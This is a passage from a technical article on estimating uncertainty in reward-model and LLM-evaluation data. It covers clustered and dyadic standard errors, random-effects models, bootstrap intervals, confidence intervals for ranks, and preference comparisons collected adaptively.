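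Suppose ten annotators each made ten of the 100 comparisons in the cited-sources example, and chose the response with the source 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4 times. The fitted probability is 0.7, so S_g is each annotator's count minus 7, and the squares of the ten values add up to 46. If the labels were independent, the sum would be about 21. The total curvature is 21, so the variance is 46/21² = 0.104 and the standard error is 0.32, compared with 0.22 from the independence formula. With the small-sample corrections explained below, the 95% interval for the weight is 0.08 to 1.62, instead of 0.42 to 1.27.

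One set of clusters may not be enough. If several annotators label the same prompts, comparisons by different annotators can share a prompt, and comparisons on different prompts can share an annotator. The economists Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller published a formula for this case in 2011. It uses three versions of the matrix, with clusters by annotator, by prompt, and by combination of the two:

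B̂_two-way = B̂_annotator + B̂_prompt − B̂_both.

The first term covers pairs of comparisons that share an annotator, and the second covers pairs that share a prompt. Pairs that share both appear in each term, so the third term subtracts them once. In small samples this subtraction can produce a negative variance, in which case the larger of the two one-way standard errors is a cautious substitute.

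Shared responses can form a web that no grouping separates. If a judge compares many pairs from a fixed set of 100 essays, the comparison of essays 1 and 2 shares an essay with that of essays 2 and 3, which shares one with that of essays 3 and 4. Statisticians call such data dyadic. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, keep the product of two score contributions whenever the two observations have a member in common, and drop all other products. For comparisons of responses, this amounts to

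n B̂_dyadic = Σ_r T_r T_rᵀ − Σ_p P_p P_pᵀ,

where T_r is the sum of the score contributions of all comparisons that involve response r, and P_p is the sum for all comparisons of the pair p. The first sum counts comparisons of the same pair twice, once under each response, and the second sum corrects for this.

Aronow and colleagues prove that the estimator becomes accurate as the number of units grows, and they extend the estimator to logistic regression. In their simulations, the outcome for a pair depended on the distance between the two units' traits and on an unobserved effect of each unit. The new standard errors were reliable with about 50 to 100 units, while the usual robust ones were far too small. With 150 units there are 11,175 pairs, and each shares a member with 296 others. In this design, the errors of two pairs that share a member have a correlation of 1/3, so a simple average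 of the outcomes would have a design effect of about 100.

Analysts seldom need the dyadic formula for reward-model data. Each response normally appears under only one prompt, so clustering by prompt already groups all comparisons that share a response. The formula is useful when items from a fixed set are compared repeatedly and the analyst estimates the effect of their features instead of a separate score for each item.

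### Choosing the clusters

One way to choose the clusters is to imagine collecting the data again. If the new round would use new annotators, the choice of annotators contributes to the estimation error, and all comparisons by one annotator belong in one cluster. A company that always employs the same 40 annotators and wants to model only their preferences can treat the differences among them as part of what it is estimating. It would still need to cluster by prompt if new prompts could change the result.

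When smaller groups lie entirely within larger ones, clustering by the larger groups is enough. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so clustering by annotator also covers comparisons that share a prompt or a response. Clusters by prompt would be too small, because they would treat an annotator's comparisons on different prompts as independent. If several annotators rank responses to the same prompts, neither kind of group lies within the other, and the two-way formula applies.

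Larger clusters allow for more forms of dependence, but there are fewer of them. If standard errors rise sharply as the clusters get larger, the smaller clusters probably did not account for some dependence. With only a few large clusters, however, the increase may be noise.

### Few clusters and unequal clusters

The downward bias from using fitted residuals is worse with few clusters. If an analyst put all the comparisons in one cluster, the score contributions in it would sum to zero and the standard error would be zero too. The most common correction, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₁, extends HC1 to clusters and multiplies the variance by

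G(n − 1) / ((G − 1)(n − d)),

where G is the number of clusters and d the number of features.

With few clusters the variance estimate is also noisy, so analysts usually take the multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.45 for seven. With seven clusters of equal size and a single weight, the uncorrected interval covers the true value about 88% of the time. CV₁ raises this to 90%, and the larger multiplier brings it to 95%.

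These corrections cannot fix the variance estimate when there are more features than clusters, because the rank of B̂_cl is at most G − 1. A linear reward model with 2,048 features, fitted to PRISM with 1,500 annotators as clusters, would therefore have at least 549 independent directions in which the estimated variance is zero. The estimate can still be useful for a response pair whose feature difference is not in one of these directions, but a system that searches for responses with low estimated uncertainty could select ones whose estimated variance is zero only because there are too few clusters.

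The cluster formula can understate the standard error even with many clusters if their sizes are very unequal. Suppose one annotator cast 500 of the 1,000 votes on chatbots A and B, and 50 others cast 10 each. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 26.4 and the true standard error of the log-odds is 0.33. The busiest annotator pulls the fitted probability halfway towards her own rate, which shrinks her residuals. As a result, the cluster formula gives on average only 29% of the true variance, and the standard error is little more than half its true size. CV₁ hardly helps, because its correction factor, G/(G − 1), is only 1.02 with 51 clusters.

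CV₃ extends HC3 by leaving out a whole cluster at a time. In this example, it doubles the busiest annotator's sum and removes almost all of the bias. The estimate is still very noisy because most of it comes from one person's deviation. MacKinnon and colleagues note that CV₂, the clustered version of HC2, is unbiased in linear regression if the errors are in fact independent with equal variances.

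### How large the effect is in real data

A simulation of route choice shows the formulas at work in a case with extreme dependence. Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, generated 10,000 trips at a time and estimated how much travellers care about distance, time and a third, artificial attribute. Each simulated traveller repeated one route on every trip. Over 500 datasets per setting, the nominal 95% intervals had this coverage for the three parameters:

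| Trips per traveller | Assuming independence | Clustered by traveller | Predicted by the design effect, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–96% | 95–96% | 95% |
| 2 | 80–83% | 93–95% | 83% |
| 5 | 62–64% | 94–95% | 62% |
| 10 | 45–49% | 93% | 46% |
| 20 | 31–34% | 93–94% | 34% |

With perfect correlation, the design effect equals the number of trips per traveller, and the predictions in the last column follow from that alone. The estimates stayed unbiased. The first row shows that clustering does little harm when the observations are independent and there are many clusters.

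Fosgerau and colleagues applied the estimator to 18,019 trips by 574 people in Denmark, about 31 each. Although real travellers vary their routes, clustering by traveller made the standard errors 3.5 to 5.1 times larger. When a dataset has no traveller identifiers, they recommend treating standard errors that assume independence as lower bounds. The same advice suits preference datasets without annotator identifiers, provided that the dependence between an annotator's comparisons is positive.

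Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on benchmark scores of language models from Anthropic. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and the multilingual test MGSM repeats the same mathematics questions in ten languages. If all clusters in a dataset had the same size, the design effect would imply these correlations:

| Data | Observations | Clusters | Clustered standard error / naive one | Implied correlation |
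|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM, mathematics | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H, reading | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Danish trips | 18,019 | 574 | 3.5 to 5.1 | 0.37 to 0.82 |

The implied correlations are too high where clusters vary in size, because large clusters contribute disproportionately to the design effect. None of these datasets contains human preferences, so they cannot be used to estimate the correlation for reward modelling.

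*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares models trained to reason at length with models that were not. Seven students judged 60 pairs of stories, 20 for each of three match-ups, and voted on overall preference and five other qualities. For each of the 18 combinations of match-up and question, the researchers fitted a logistic model with random effects for annotator and story pair. The annotator effects had the larger variance in 12 of the 18 fits.

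The median variances on the log-odds scale were 0.38 for annotators and 0.28 for story pairs. Near an even split, these correspond to correlations of roughly 0.10 between votes by the same annotator and 0.07 between votes on the same pair. Because each annotator cast 20 votes and each pair received seven, annotators add about 1.8 to the design effect and pairs add about 0.4. This raises the design effect from 1 to about 3.2, so the standard error is about 1.8 times what it would be if the votes were independent.

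The choice of clusters changed the conclusions. When the researchers resampled story pairs, 10 of the 18 intervals excluded an even split. When they resampled annotators, only 5 did, the same number as with the random-effects model. For overall preference, GPT-5 with automatic reasoning length won 60% of 140 votes against the older GPT-4o. Treating the votes as independent gives an interval of 52% to 68%, while the random-effects model gives 43% to 78%.

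The researchers also left out each annotator in turn and found that the reasoning models' overall win rate, 55.2%, moved by at most 4.1 points. They take this as a sign that no individual drives the results, but the same figures imply considerable uncertainty. The two most extreme annotators preferred the reasoning models 80% and 36.7% of the time, and leaving out each one moves the overall win rate by 4.1 and 3.1 points respectively. These two shifts alone give a jackknife standard error of at least 4.8 points, twice the 2.4 points that the independence formula gives for 420 votes.

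Seven annotators are also too few to estimate precisely how much annotators vary, and literary taste may vary more than judgements of factual answers. Where reward-model training data include annotator identifiers, measuring the correlation within annotators would take little extra work. Liu, Lu and Sun had identifiers for PRISM but computed only the intervals that assume independence. With about 28 comparisons per annotator, a correlation of 0.02 would give a design effect of 1.5, and the 0.10 from the story comparisons would give 3.7.

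If one language model labels a whole dataset, there is only one annotator cluster, and no formula can estimate from those labels how much another judge would differ. In the story experiment, an automatic judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs. An interval that treats these labels as independent runs from 91% to almost 100%, far above the model's 55.2% share of human votes. Changing the judge's prompt or settings is of limited help, because the versions may share the same preferences. All five versions of this judge favoured the reasoning models, and three of the five used the same language model.

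### Modelling the dependence with random effects

Clustering corrects the variance of an existing fit. A random-effects model changes the fit. One version gives annotator a her own weights, θ + b_a, and assumes that the deviations b_a follow a normal distribution:

P(annotator a prefers the first response) = σ((θ + b_a)ᵀz), with b_a ~ N(0, Σ).

The model estimates Σ along with θ, so it can show which tastes vary most between annotators. It can include prompt effects in the same way. This approach fits Gelman's advice to model clustering directly.

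A random-effects model can also make the estimate more precise. When one annotator has cast half of the 1,000 votes, the ordinary fit gives her half of the influence, and clustering can at best report the resulting standard error of 0.33. A random-effects model with the correlation set to its true value, 0.1, gives her less than 4% of the influence, because her 500 votes mostly repeat the same personal taste, and this lowers the standard error to about 0.12.

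These gains depend on additional assumptions. MacKinnon and colleagues object that specifying the form of the dependence defeats the purpose of a method that should work for any form. Aronow and colleagues say that random-effects models are sensitive to errors in the model for the mean, whereas the standard errors they propose remain valid for the best approximation. They also found random-effects models too slow to compute in a typical international relations application. For a reward model with 2,048 features, an unrestricted Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far more than 42,306 comparisons can determine. An analyst would therefore have to let only a few weights vary, such as those on length and tone.

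Random effects can also change what the fit estimates. In the earlier example, two equal groups of annotators have reward differences of +3 and −1, and their pooled log-odds are 0.45. Clustering still estimates 0.45 but widens the interval. With many votes from each annotator, a random-effects model estimates something close to the average reward difference, which is 1, because repeated votes show how much the individual rates differ. If each annotator votes only once, the data don't contain this information, and it would have to come from the normal distribution assumed in the model.

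## Bootstrap intervals

The sandwich and cluster-robust formulas come from an expansion around the fitted weights. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces that algebra with computation. The analyst treats the dataset as the population, draws many new datasets from it, refits the reward model to each one and measures how much the results vary.

### The algorithm

1. Draw n comparisons at random, with replacement, from the n in the dataset. Each draw takes the prompt, both responses and the label together. Some comparisons appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
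2. Refit the reward model to the resample, which gives weights θ̂*.
3. Compute the reward difference of interest, zᵀθ̂*.
4. Repeat these steps, usually between 1,000 and 10,000 times.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the reward differences.

In the cited-sources example, the response with a source won 70 of 100 comparisons. Its wins in a resample follow a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.7, so the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 61 and 79 wins. The bootstrap interval for the weight therefore runs from log(61/39) = 0.45 to log(79/21) = 1.32. The interval from the Fisher information is 0.42 to 1.27.

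### What each version assumes

A resample amounts to a set of random weights. If wᵢ counts how often comparison i appears, refitting solves Σᵢ wᵢ(cᵢ − σ(θᵀzᵢ))zᵢ = 0. Expanding this equation around θ̂, with Â and ŝᵢ as in the sandwich estimator, gives

θ̂* − θ̂ ≈ Â⁻¹ × (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)ŝᵢ.

The weights have mean 1, variance close to 1 and a slight negative correlation, which has no effect here because the ŝᵢ sum to zero. The variance of θ̂* over the resamples is therefore approximately Â⁻¹B̂Â⁻¹/n, which is the sandwich estimate. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) proves this equivalence for a broad class of fitted models.

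Any independent weights with mean 1 and variance 1 give the same variance as resampling, so the analyst can draw weights directly instead, for instance from a Poisson or an exponential distribution. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (Chou, 2021) uses Poisson weights to update all the refits as each record arrives, so the record can then be deleted.

The parametric bootstrap keeps the response pairs and simulates new labels from the fitted probabilities. The simulated score contributions have variance p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ, which averages to Â, so the variance of θ̂* is Â⁻¹/n. This is the Fisher variance, and it depends on the preference model being correct because every simulated dataset follows that model. In the two-value example, resampling reproduces the sandwich standard error of 0.065, while simulating labels reproduces the Fisher standard error of 0.059.

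Neither method accounts for dependence. In the earlier example of 50 annotators with 20 votes each on two chatbots, resampling single votes gives a standard error of 0.065 instead of the true 0.110, because it breaks up each person's votes. Drawing 50 annotators with replacement, each with all 20 votes, gives about 0.11. Chou gets the same effect with random weights by seeding the random number generator with the cluster's identifier, so all records from one cluster receive the same weight.

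| Version | What varies between draws | Formula it approximates | Independent comparisons needed? | Correct preference model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled comparisons | Pairs and labels | Sandwich | Yes | No |
| One random weight per comparison | Weights | Sandwich | Yes | No |
| Simulated labels | Labels only | Fisher | Yes | Yes |
| Resampled clusters | Whole clusters | Cluster-robust | Only between clusters | No |

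Some analysts resample clusters and then resample within each cluster. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) does this with 53 clusters and notes that the procedure is not a full two-way resample, although the clusters share cases. The second stage also counts some noise twice, because the annotators' observed rates already differ partly by chance. In the chatbot example, the second stage would make the standard error about 14% too large.

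### The choice of unit in recent studies

The units an analyst resamples are the ones assumed to differ if someone ran the study again. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four language models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 groups of papers, and an automatic judge compared all six pairs of proposals in each group. Resampling single pairs treats the six comparisons as independent, although they share four proposals and one set of papers. Resampling whole groups made the intervals for the models' scores 11% to 27% wider, which implies design effects of 1.2 to 1.6. Both methods keep the judge fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of judge.

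*GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two resampling units. It ranks language-model agents by comparing the documents they produce for 220 office tasks. For the main ranking, it resamples wins, ties and losses separately within each pair of agents. This treats pairs as independent, although one poor document can lose to several rivals. For three further-trained versions of one agent, each compared with its starting point, it resamples whole tasks and keeps all three outcomes on a task together. The two methods give the same interval for any one version against the starting point, since only one pair is involved, but different intervals for the gap between two versions. If the starting agent did badly on a task, both versions probably beat it, and this shared advantage cancels in the gap only if the task's outcomes are resampled together.

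Sometimes the data don't allow resampling by the right unit. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) resamples single votes from Compar:IA, a French arena for language models, and notes that this cannot account for people who voted repeatedly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes the same limitation in its Arena data, which omit voters' identities. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting pages to HTML, resamples 1,113 blocks of pages, with outcomes predicted by a model of human preferences. The resampling leaves that model fixed, so the intervals would stay narrow even if its predictions were wrong.

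### From draws to an interval

The percentile interval in the algorithm above can be converted to other scales by transforming its endpoints. Applying the logistic function to them gives an interval of 61% to 79% for the win probability, the same as resampling that probability directly.

The pivot interval instead uses the distribution of θ̂* − θ̂ to approximate that of the error θ̂ − θ. It runs from 2θ̂ − q₉₇.₅ to 2θ̂ − q₂.₅, where q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the bootstrap draws. A long upper tail in the draws therefore moves the interval's lower endpoint down.

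The studentised interval also recomputes the standard error in every resample. The analyst collects the values of t* = (θ̂* − θ̂)/se*, takes their percentiles and uses them in place of ±1.96. For the weight of 0.85, the methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Fisher standard error | 0.42 to 1.27 |
| Percentile | 0.45 to 1.32 |
| Pivot | 0.37 to 1.25 |
| Studentised | 0.42 to 1.27 |

The choice of interval method hardly matters with 100 independent comparisons, but it does matter with few clusters. When ten annotators supplied those 100 comparisons, the cluster-robust interval with a t multiplier ran from 0.08 to 1.62. Resampling the ten annotators and taking percentiles gives 0.28 to 1.59, which is 15% narrower because the percentile method does not allow for noise in the variance estimate. The studentised method accounts for this noise through the variation in se*.

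The studentised bootstrap can be unreliable when standard errors vary greatly between resamples. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items 1,000 times and refitted a logistic regression each time. For one coefficient about harmful answers, the large-sample p-value was 0.025 and the studentised bootstrap gave 0.18, although 99.5% of the refitted coefficients had the same sign. The outcome hardly varied in a few resamples, which made their standard errors unstable and widened the distribution of t*. The paper treats the p-value of 0.025 as its main result. But large-sample formulas are also unreliable with only 20 clusters (the test items), so the disagreement is a reason to regard the effect as unsettled.

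### The Chatbot Arena simulation

Chiang and colleagues compared pivot bootstrap intervals with sandwich intervals in two experiments before choosing the sandwich for their leaderboard. In the first, they replayed 213,576 real votes and compared the intervals at different sample sizes. The sandwich intervals were more stable than the bootstrap ones, and were wider in small samples and narrower in large samples. The researchers then widened both kinds of interval to cover all the models' scores at once. Because the true scores are unknown, they measured coverage against the scores fitted to the full set of votes. Both kinds had 100% coverage, which is little evidence of which is better calibrated.

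In the second experiment, Chiang and colleagues drew each model's true score from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, which favours values near 0 and 1, and simulated votes from the Bradley–Terry model. The two kinds of interval had almost identical widths, and they expected both to have good coverage in practice. In a related simulation in the main text, with 20 trials, coverage centred on the nominal level regardless of the number of models.

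The expansion above predicts this close match for large samples, so the simulation mainly confirms that the samples were large enough. It could not test two assumptions that preference data usually break, that the model is correct and that votes are independent. The simulated votes came from the fitted model itself, so the Fisher formula would have worked as well. They were also independent, whereas about 90,000 people cast the roughly 243,000 real votes collected by January 2024, an average of 2.7 each. If one person's votes are correlated, intervals from the bootstrap over votes and the ordinary sandwich are too narrow by the same amount, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. The simulated scores also differed by at most 1, so no model won more than 73% of its comparisons with another. This made lopsided records, which cause the bootstrap the most trouble, unlikely.

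### Resamples without a finite estimate

A dataset can have a finite fit even when many of its resamples do not. In the earlier example, only five of 1,000 comparisons are between a response with a table and one without, and the response with the table won three. In 13% of resamples, the response with the table wins every such comparison that appears, and the fitted weight is infinite. In another 4%, it loses them all, and the weight is minus infinity. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the 95% percentile interval covers every possible value. The standard deviation of the bootstrap estimates is undefined, whereas the sandwich estimator gives a standard error of 0.91.

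When a bootstrap resample has no finite estimate, the fitting software often stops at some large number and reports it as the estimate, which conceals the failure. Discarding these resamples is no better, because they show how weakly the data constrain the estimate.

A small ridge penalty makes every fit finite, so *AmbiHTMLBench* subtracts 0.0005 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. In the table example, this penalty would give an interval from about −6 to 7, and a stronger one would shorten it without any new data. Exponential random weights are a cleaner solution because they are never zero. Every draw keeps all five comparisons, and its fit is finite whenever the original fit is. The resulting interval runs from −1.4 to 2.6.

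Wang and colleagues decided in advance that if one model won essentially all its comparisons against another, they would report ranks and head-to-head results and use the size of the scores only as a diagnostic.

On a leaderboard, a resample can also omit every comparison between two groups of models, so that score differences across the groups can't be estimated. If only three comparisons link the groups, this happens in about 5% of resamples. Su and colleagues kept an extra model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the fit only to connect their comparisons. They resampled outcomes within each pair of agents, so every pair kept its comparisons in every resample and the connection could not break.

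### Few clusters and the score bootstrap

Resampling clusters can remove a feature. If only two of ten annotators saw responses with tables, 11% of resamples contain neither annotator, leaving the weight on tables undefined. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) reports the same problem in policy evaluation when few clusters receive a treatment, and warns that discarding such resamples can bias the variance.

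The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every draw. In linear regression, it multiplies all the residuals in a cluster by one random sign and builds new outcomes from them. This doesn't work for preference labels, which must be 0 or 1, because reversing a residual generally doesn't produce a valid label. For a reward model, the analyst can use the score bootstrap, which applies the sign to the cluster's summed score contributions instead and needs no refitting.

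To test whether the weight on citing a source is zero, take the ten annotators who chose the source 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4 times out of ten. If the weight were zero, each predicted probability would be 0.5, and the annotators' score sums would be their counts minus 5:

5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, −1, −1.

These add up to 20. The total is at least 20 in either direction for 3.5% of the possible sign patterns, so the p-value is 0.035. That agrees with the t-based interval, which just excludes zero. Repeating the test for other values of the weight and keeping those it does not reject gives a confidence interval.

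With five clusters, random signs have only 32 possible patterns, and two of them always produce the most extreme total, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 6.25%. When clusters differ greatly in size, one busy annotator's sign can also dominate every draw. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reduces this second problem in linear regression by computing the sums from fits that leave out each cluster in turn.

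In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) asked 65 people to make about 12 choices each between infographics. Their standard errors assume the choices are independent, and they estimate that a within-person correlation of 0.05 would raise the standard errors by 47%. They recommend a wild cluster bootstrap with 10,000 draws but did not run one.

### Ranks

Ranking the models in every resample and taking percentiles of the ranks gives misleading intervals when models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose ten models are equally good and their estimated scores have independent errors with a standard error of 1. The highest and lowest estimates will typically differ by about 3.1 by chance. Resamples vary around these estimates, so the model with the lowest estimate beats the one with the highest in only about 1.5% of resamples, and it ranks first even less often. The 95% interval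 for its rank therefore excludes first place, even though no other model is better.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks can fall short of their confidence level because a rank jumps when two scores cross. The bootstrap reproduces the size of the errors correctly, but it centres them on the estimated gaps between scores, and the ranks are computed as if those gaps were real. More data do not help if the models are truly tied. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) found in simulations that joint bootstrap intervals for ranks fell short of their confidence level unless the true values were very far apart, and advises against using them.

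One remedy is to draw only m of the n comparisons, so that the resampling noise is larger than the noise in the estimated gaps. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) applied this to school results with m set to 35.5% of n. The intervals for the schools' ranks became 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. Choosing m is hard because a small m makes clear differences look doubtful.

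*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) bootstraps the differences between scores instead. Like Avelar Menendez and colleagues, it derives ranks from intervals that cover all the differences at once. A difference changes continuously, even at a tie, so the method is valid in large samples however many ties there are.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) also shows that ranks can depend strongly on the resampling unit. It draws m of the N tasks in a benchmark to decide which language models share the leading tier. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the tier held 13 models with tasks drawn from the whole pool, 12 with tasks drawn within each repository and 4 with a wild bootstrap over repositories. Twelve clusters give a noisy variance estimate, so the last result does not show that clustering made the ranking more precise.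 The paper presents the comparison as a stress test, and its theory does not establish that the test is calibrated.

Even when models are far apart, agreement among resamples addresses only sampling error. Wang and colleagues recovered the same order of four models in all 10,000 resamples, whichever unit they resampled. Another 200 groups of papers would therefore be unlikely to change the order. But the resamples all used one judge's verdicts, so they could not test whether the order depended on the judge. A second judge, from a different model family, gave the same order.

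### Shortcuts for large models

Developers can refit a linear reward model 2,000 times on stored features, but they cannot retrain a large network that many times. They can retrain only a handful of networks, which is too few to estimate a 2.5th percentile.

If the reward model is linear in its final features, one Newton step from θ̂ can replace each refit. The cheapest version keeps the original curvature and uses the expansion from the start of this section. The analyst computes one number per comparison for the reward difference of interest,

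aᵢ = zᵀÂ⁻¹ŝᵢ,

and each bootstrap draw is then zᵀθ̂ + (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)aᵢ. For 273,000 comparisons, a draw takes 273,000 multiplications and no further access to the text or the network.

These draws reproduce the sandwich variance with some simulation noise, so the sandwich formula is simpler for a single standard error. The draws are more useful when a quantity combines many reward differences, such as the largest standardised error among a hundred candidate responses. In each draw, the analyst applies the same weights to all the differences, which preserves their correlations.

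The linear shortcut loses the skewness of the full bootstrap. In the cited-sources example, the full bootstrap gives a percentile interval of 0.45 to 1.32, while the shortcut gives 0.42 to 1.28. Giordano and colleagues add higher-order terms, which reuse the same factorised matrix. Adding only the second-order term gives an interval of 0.46 to 1.31.

Such an expansion cannot show that an estimate is infinite. In the example with five comparisons involving tables, a draw that contains each of the three wins once and neither loss has no finite fit, but the linear shortcut gives a weight of 1.4. Fully refitting the model on a few of the most extreme draws shows whether this has happened.

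## Comparisons chosen in the light of earlier labels

The cluster formulas and the cluster bootstrap account for comparisons that share an annotator or a prompt, but they assume that earlier labels do not influence which pairs annotators see later. Developers often break this assumption because labels are expensive and some pairs are more informative than others. In active learning, a rule uses the labels collected so far to pick the next pair. In iterative training, developers train a policy on the first labels, collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and refit the reward model.

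Iterative training changes the sample even without an explicit selection rule. If the policy has learned to cite a source in every answer, both responses in each new pair cite one. The feature difference for sources is then zero, so the new labels provide no further information about that weight.

### A selection rule

A common rule in active learning, D-optimality, picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. Let J be that matrix for the comparisons so far, and V = J⁻¹ the estimated variance of the weights. Adding a pair with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

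1 + p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀVz.

The rule therefore picks the candidate with the largest p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀVz, which is the variance of its label times the variance of its estimated reward difference. After each label or batch, the developers refit the model and rescore the remaining candidates. Liu, Shi and Sun also describe a rule that uses the variance of the reward difference alone, and a D-optimal method that chooses the annotator along with the pair.

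Suppose responses with a source have won 70 of 100 comparisons against responses without one, and responses with a table have won 12 of 20. The two features have not yet appeared in the same comparison. The information is 21 for the source weight and 4.8 for the table weight, and the candidates score as follows:

| Next pair | Predicted win rate of the first response | Variance of the reward difference | D-optimal score |
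|---|---|---|---|
| Source against neither | 70% | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Table against neither | 60% | 0.208 | 0.050 |
| Source and table against neither | 78% | 0.256 | 0.044 |
| Source against table | 61% | 0.256 | 0.061 |

The rule selects the pair in which one response has a source and the other has a table. Over many rounds, the sample comes to consist mostly of pairs with unusual feature differences and fairly even predicted win rates, regardless of how often the policy produces such pairs. The predicted win rates depend on weights fitted to earlier labels, so the choice of pairs depends on those labels too.

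### What survives if the preference model is correct

Let H be everything observed before comparison t. If the selection rule uses only H, and the label depends on H only through the chosen pair, a correct preference model gives

E[(cₜ − σ(θ*ᵀzₜ))zₜ | H, zₜ] = 0.

A martingale difference sequence is one in which every term has mean zero given everything that came before it. Its terms can depend on one another, but they are uncorrelated, because the later of any two terms still averages zero once the earlier one is known, so their product averages zero too. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances, as it is for independent comparisons.

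Repeated labels from one annotator can break this property, because her earlier labels help predict her next score contribution. Adaptively chosen comparisons therefore still need clustering by annotator.

Uncorrelated terms are not enough for a normal limit. The estimation error is approximately Jₙ⁻¹ times the sum of the score contributions, and under adaptive selection Jₙ depends on the same labels as that sum. In 1982 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei gave a sufficient condition for linear regression, known as stability. In its logistic version, there must be non-random matrices Rₙ such that

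Rₙ⁻¹Jₙ^(1/2) → the identity matrix, in probability,

and no single comparison may contribute more than a vanishing share of the information. In other words, if the team repeated the whole project, it would end up with nearly the same information matrix. The usual interval is then valid in large samples, with no change to the formula.

D-optimal selection from a fixed pool of pairs usually satisfies the condition. As the fitted weights converge, its selections approach those it would make if θ* were known, and only one information matrix maximises the determinant. Rules that concentrate on whatever looks best are more likely to violate the condition.

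### A case in which the information does not settle

Suppose that neither sources nor tables affect annotators' choices, so both true weights are zero. A team collects 100 comparisons on each feature, then collects another 800 on the feature with the higher fitted weight. The team ends up with either 225 or 25 units of information about the source weight, with equal probability. Multiplying every sample size by a thousand would leave the ratio just as random, so stability fails.

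If sources look good by chance in the earlier labels, the 800 new comparisons reduce the error, but if they look bad by chance, nothing corrects the estimate. On average, the fitted source weight is 0.11 too low when the team neglects sources and 0.01 too high when it pursues them, so it is 0.05 too low overall. Its distribution combines a narrow peak with a wide one that leans to the left, and it does not become normal as the samples grow.

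The two-sided 95% interval still has 95% coverage in this example, because too many misses on one side happen to be offset by too few on the other. When the team neglects sources, the interval lies entirely below the true weight in 4.9% of cases and entirely above it in fewer than 0.1%. A team that read these intervals as evidence that annotators dislike sources would be wrong nearly twice as often as the nominal 2.5%.

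If one feature were clearly better, the team would pick it in almost every repetition, and the information would vary little between repetitions. But a gap that is small relative to the first-round standard error has almost the same effect as an exact tie.

Two-sided coverage can also fail when adaptation is continual. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, studied bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward. They used Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with its current probability of being the best. With two equally good actions and 1,000 rounds, the standardised error of the ordinary estimate was visibly non-normal. A second simulation used yes-or-no rewards and a correct logistic model. Nominal 90% confidence regions from the ordinary fit had coverage well below 90%, and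 more data did not improve it.

### A wrong preference model gives a moving target

If the model is wrong, the mean of a score contribution given its pair is (p − q)z, where p is the true probability and q is the model's probability. The score contributions are then generally no longer a martingale difference sequence, and the pseudo-true parameter changes as the selection rule changes the mix of pairs.

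In the earlier one-feature example, where no single weight fits the win probabilities at both z = 1 and z = 3, D-optimal selection shifts the target substantially. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 comparisons, 90% of them at z = 1, and fits a weight near 0.70. The D-optimal score is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂)z², which is 0.22 at z = 1 and 0.86 at z = 3, so the rule selects z = 3. It keeps selecting z = 3 as the weight falls, and after 9,000 such comparisons the fitted weight is near 0.47.

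Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the model is correct. When it is wrong, the best-fitting approximation depends on how the algorithm selects actions, so they list inference for that approximation as an open problem.

### Weighting towards a fixed distribution of pairs

Inverse-probability weighting keeps the target in place. The analyst first fixes a distribution Q of pairs for which the fit should be best. If the selection rule chose pair a at time t with probability πₜ(a), that comparison gets the weight

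wₜ = Q(a)/πₜ(a).

A pair that the rule favours counts for less, and the selection probabilities cancel in the average. Given the past, the mean of the weighted score contribution is

Σ_a πₜ(a) × [Q(a)/πₜ(a)] × (p_a − q_a)z_a = Σ_a Q(a)(p_a − q_a)z_a,

which is zero at the pseudo-true parameter for Q. The weighted contributions are therefore a martingale difference sequence even if the preference model is wrong. The variance comes from the weighted sandwich, provided that both of its matrices settle.

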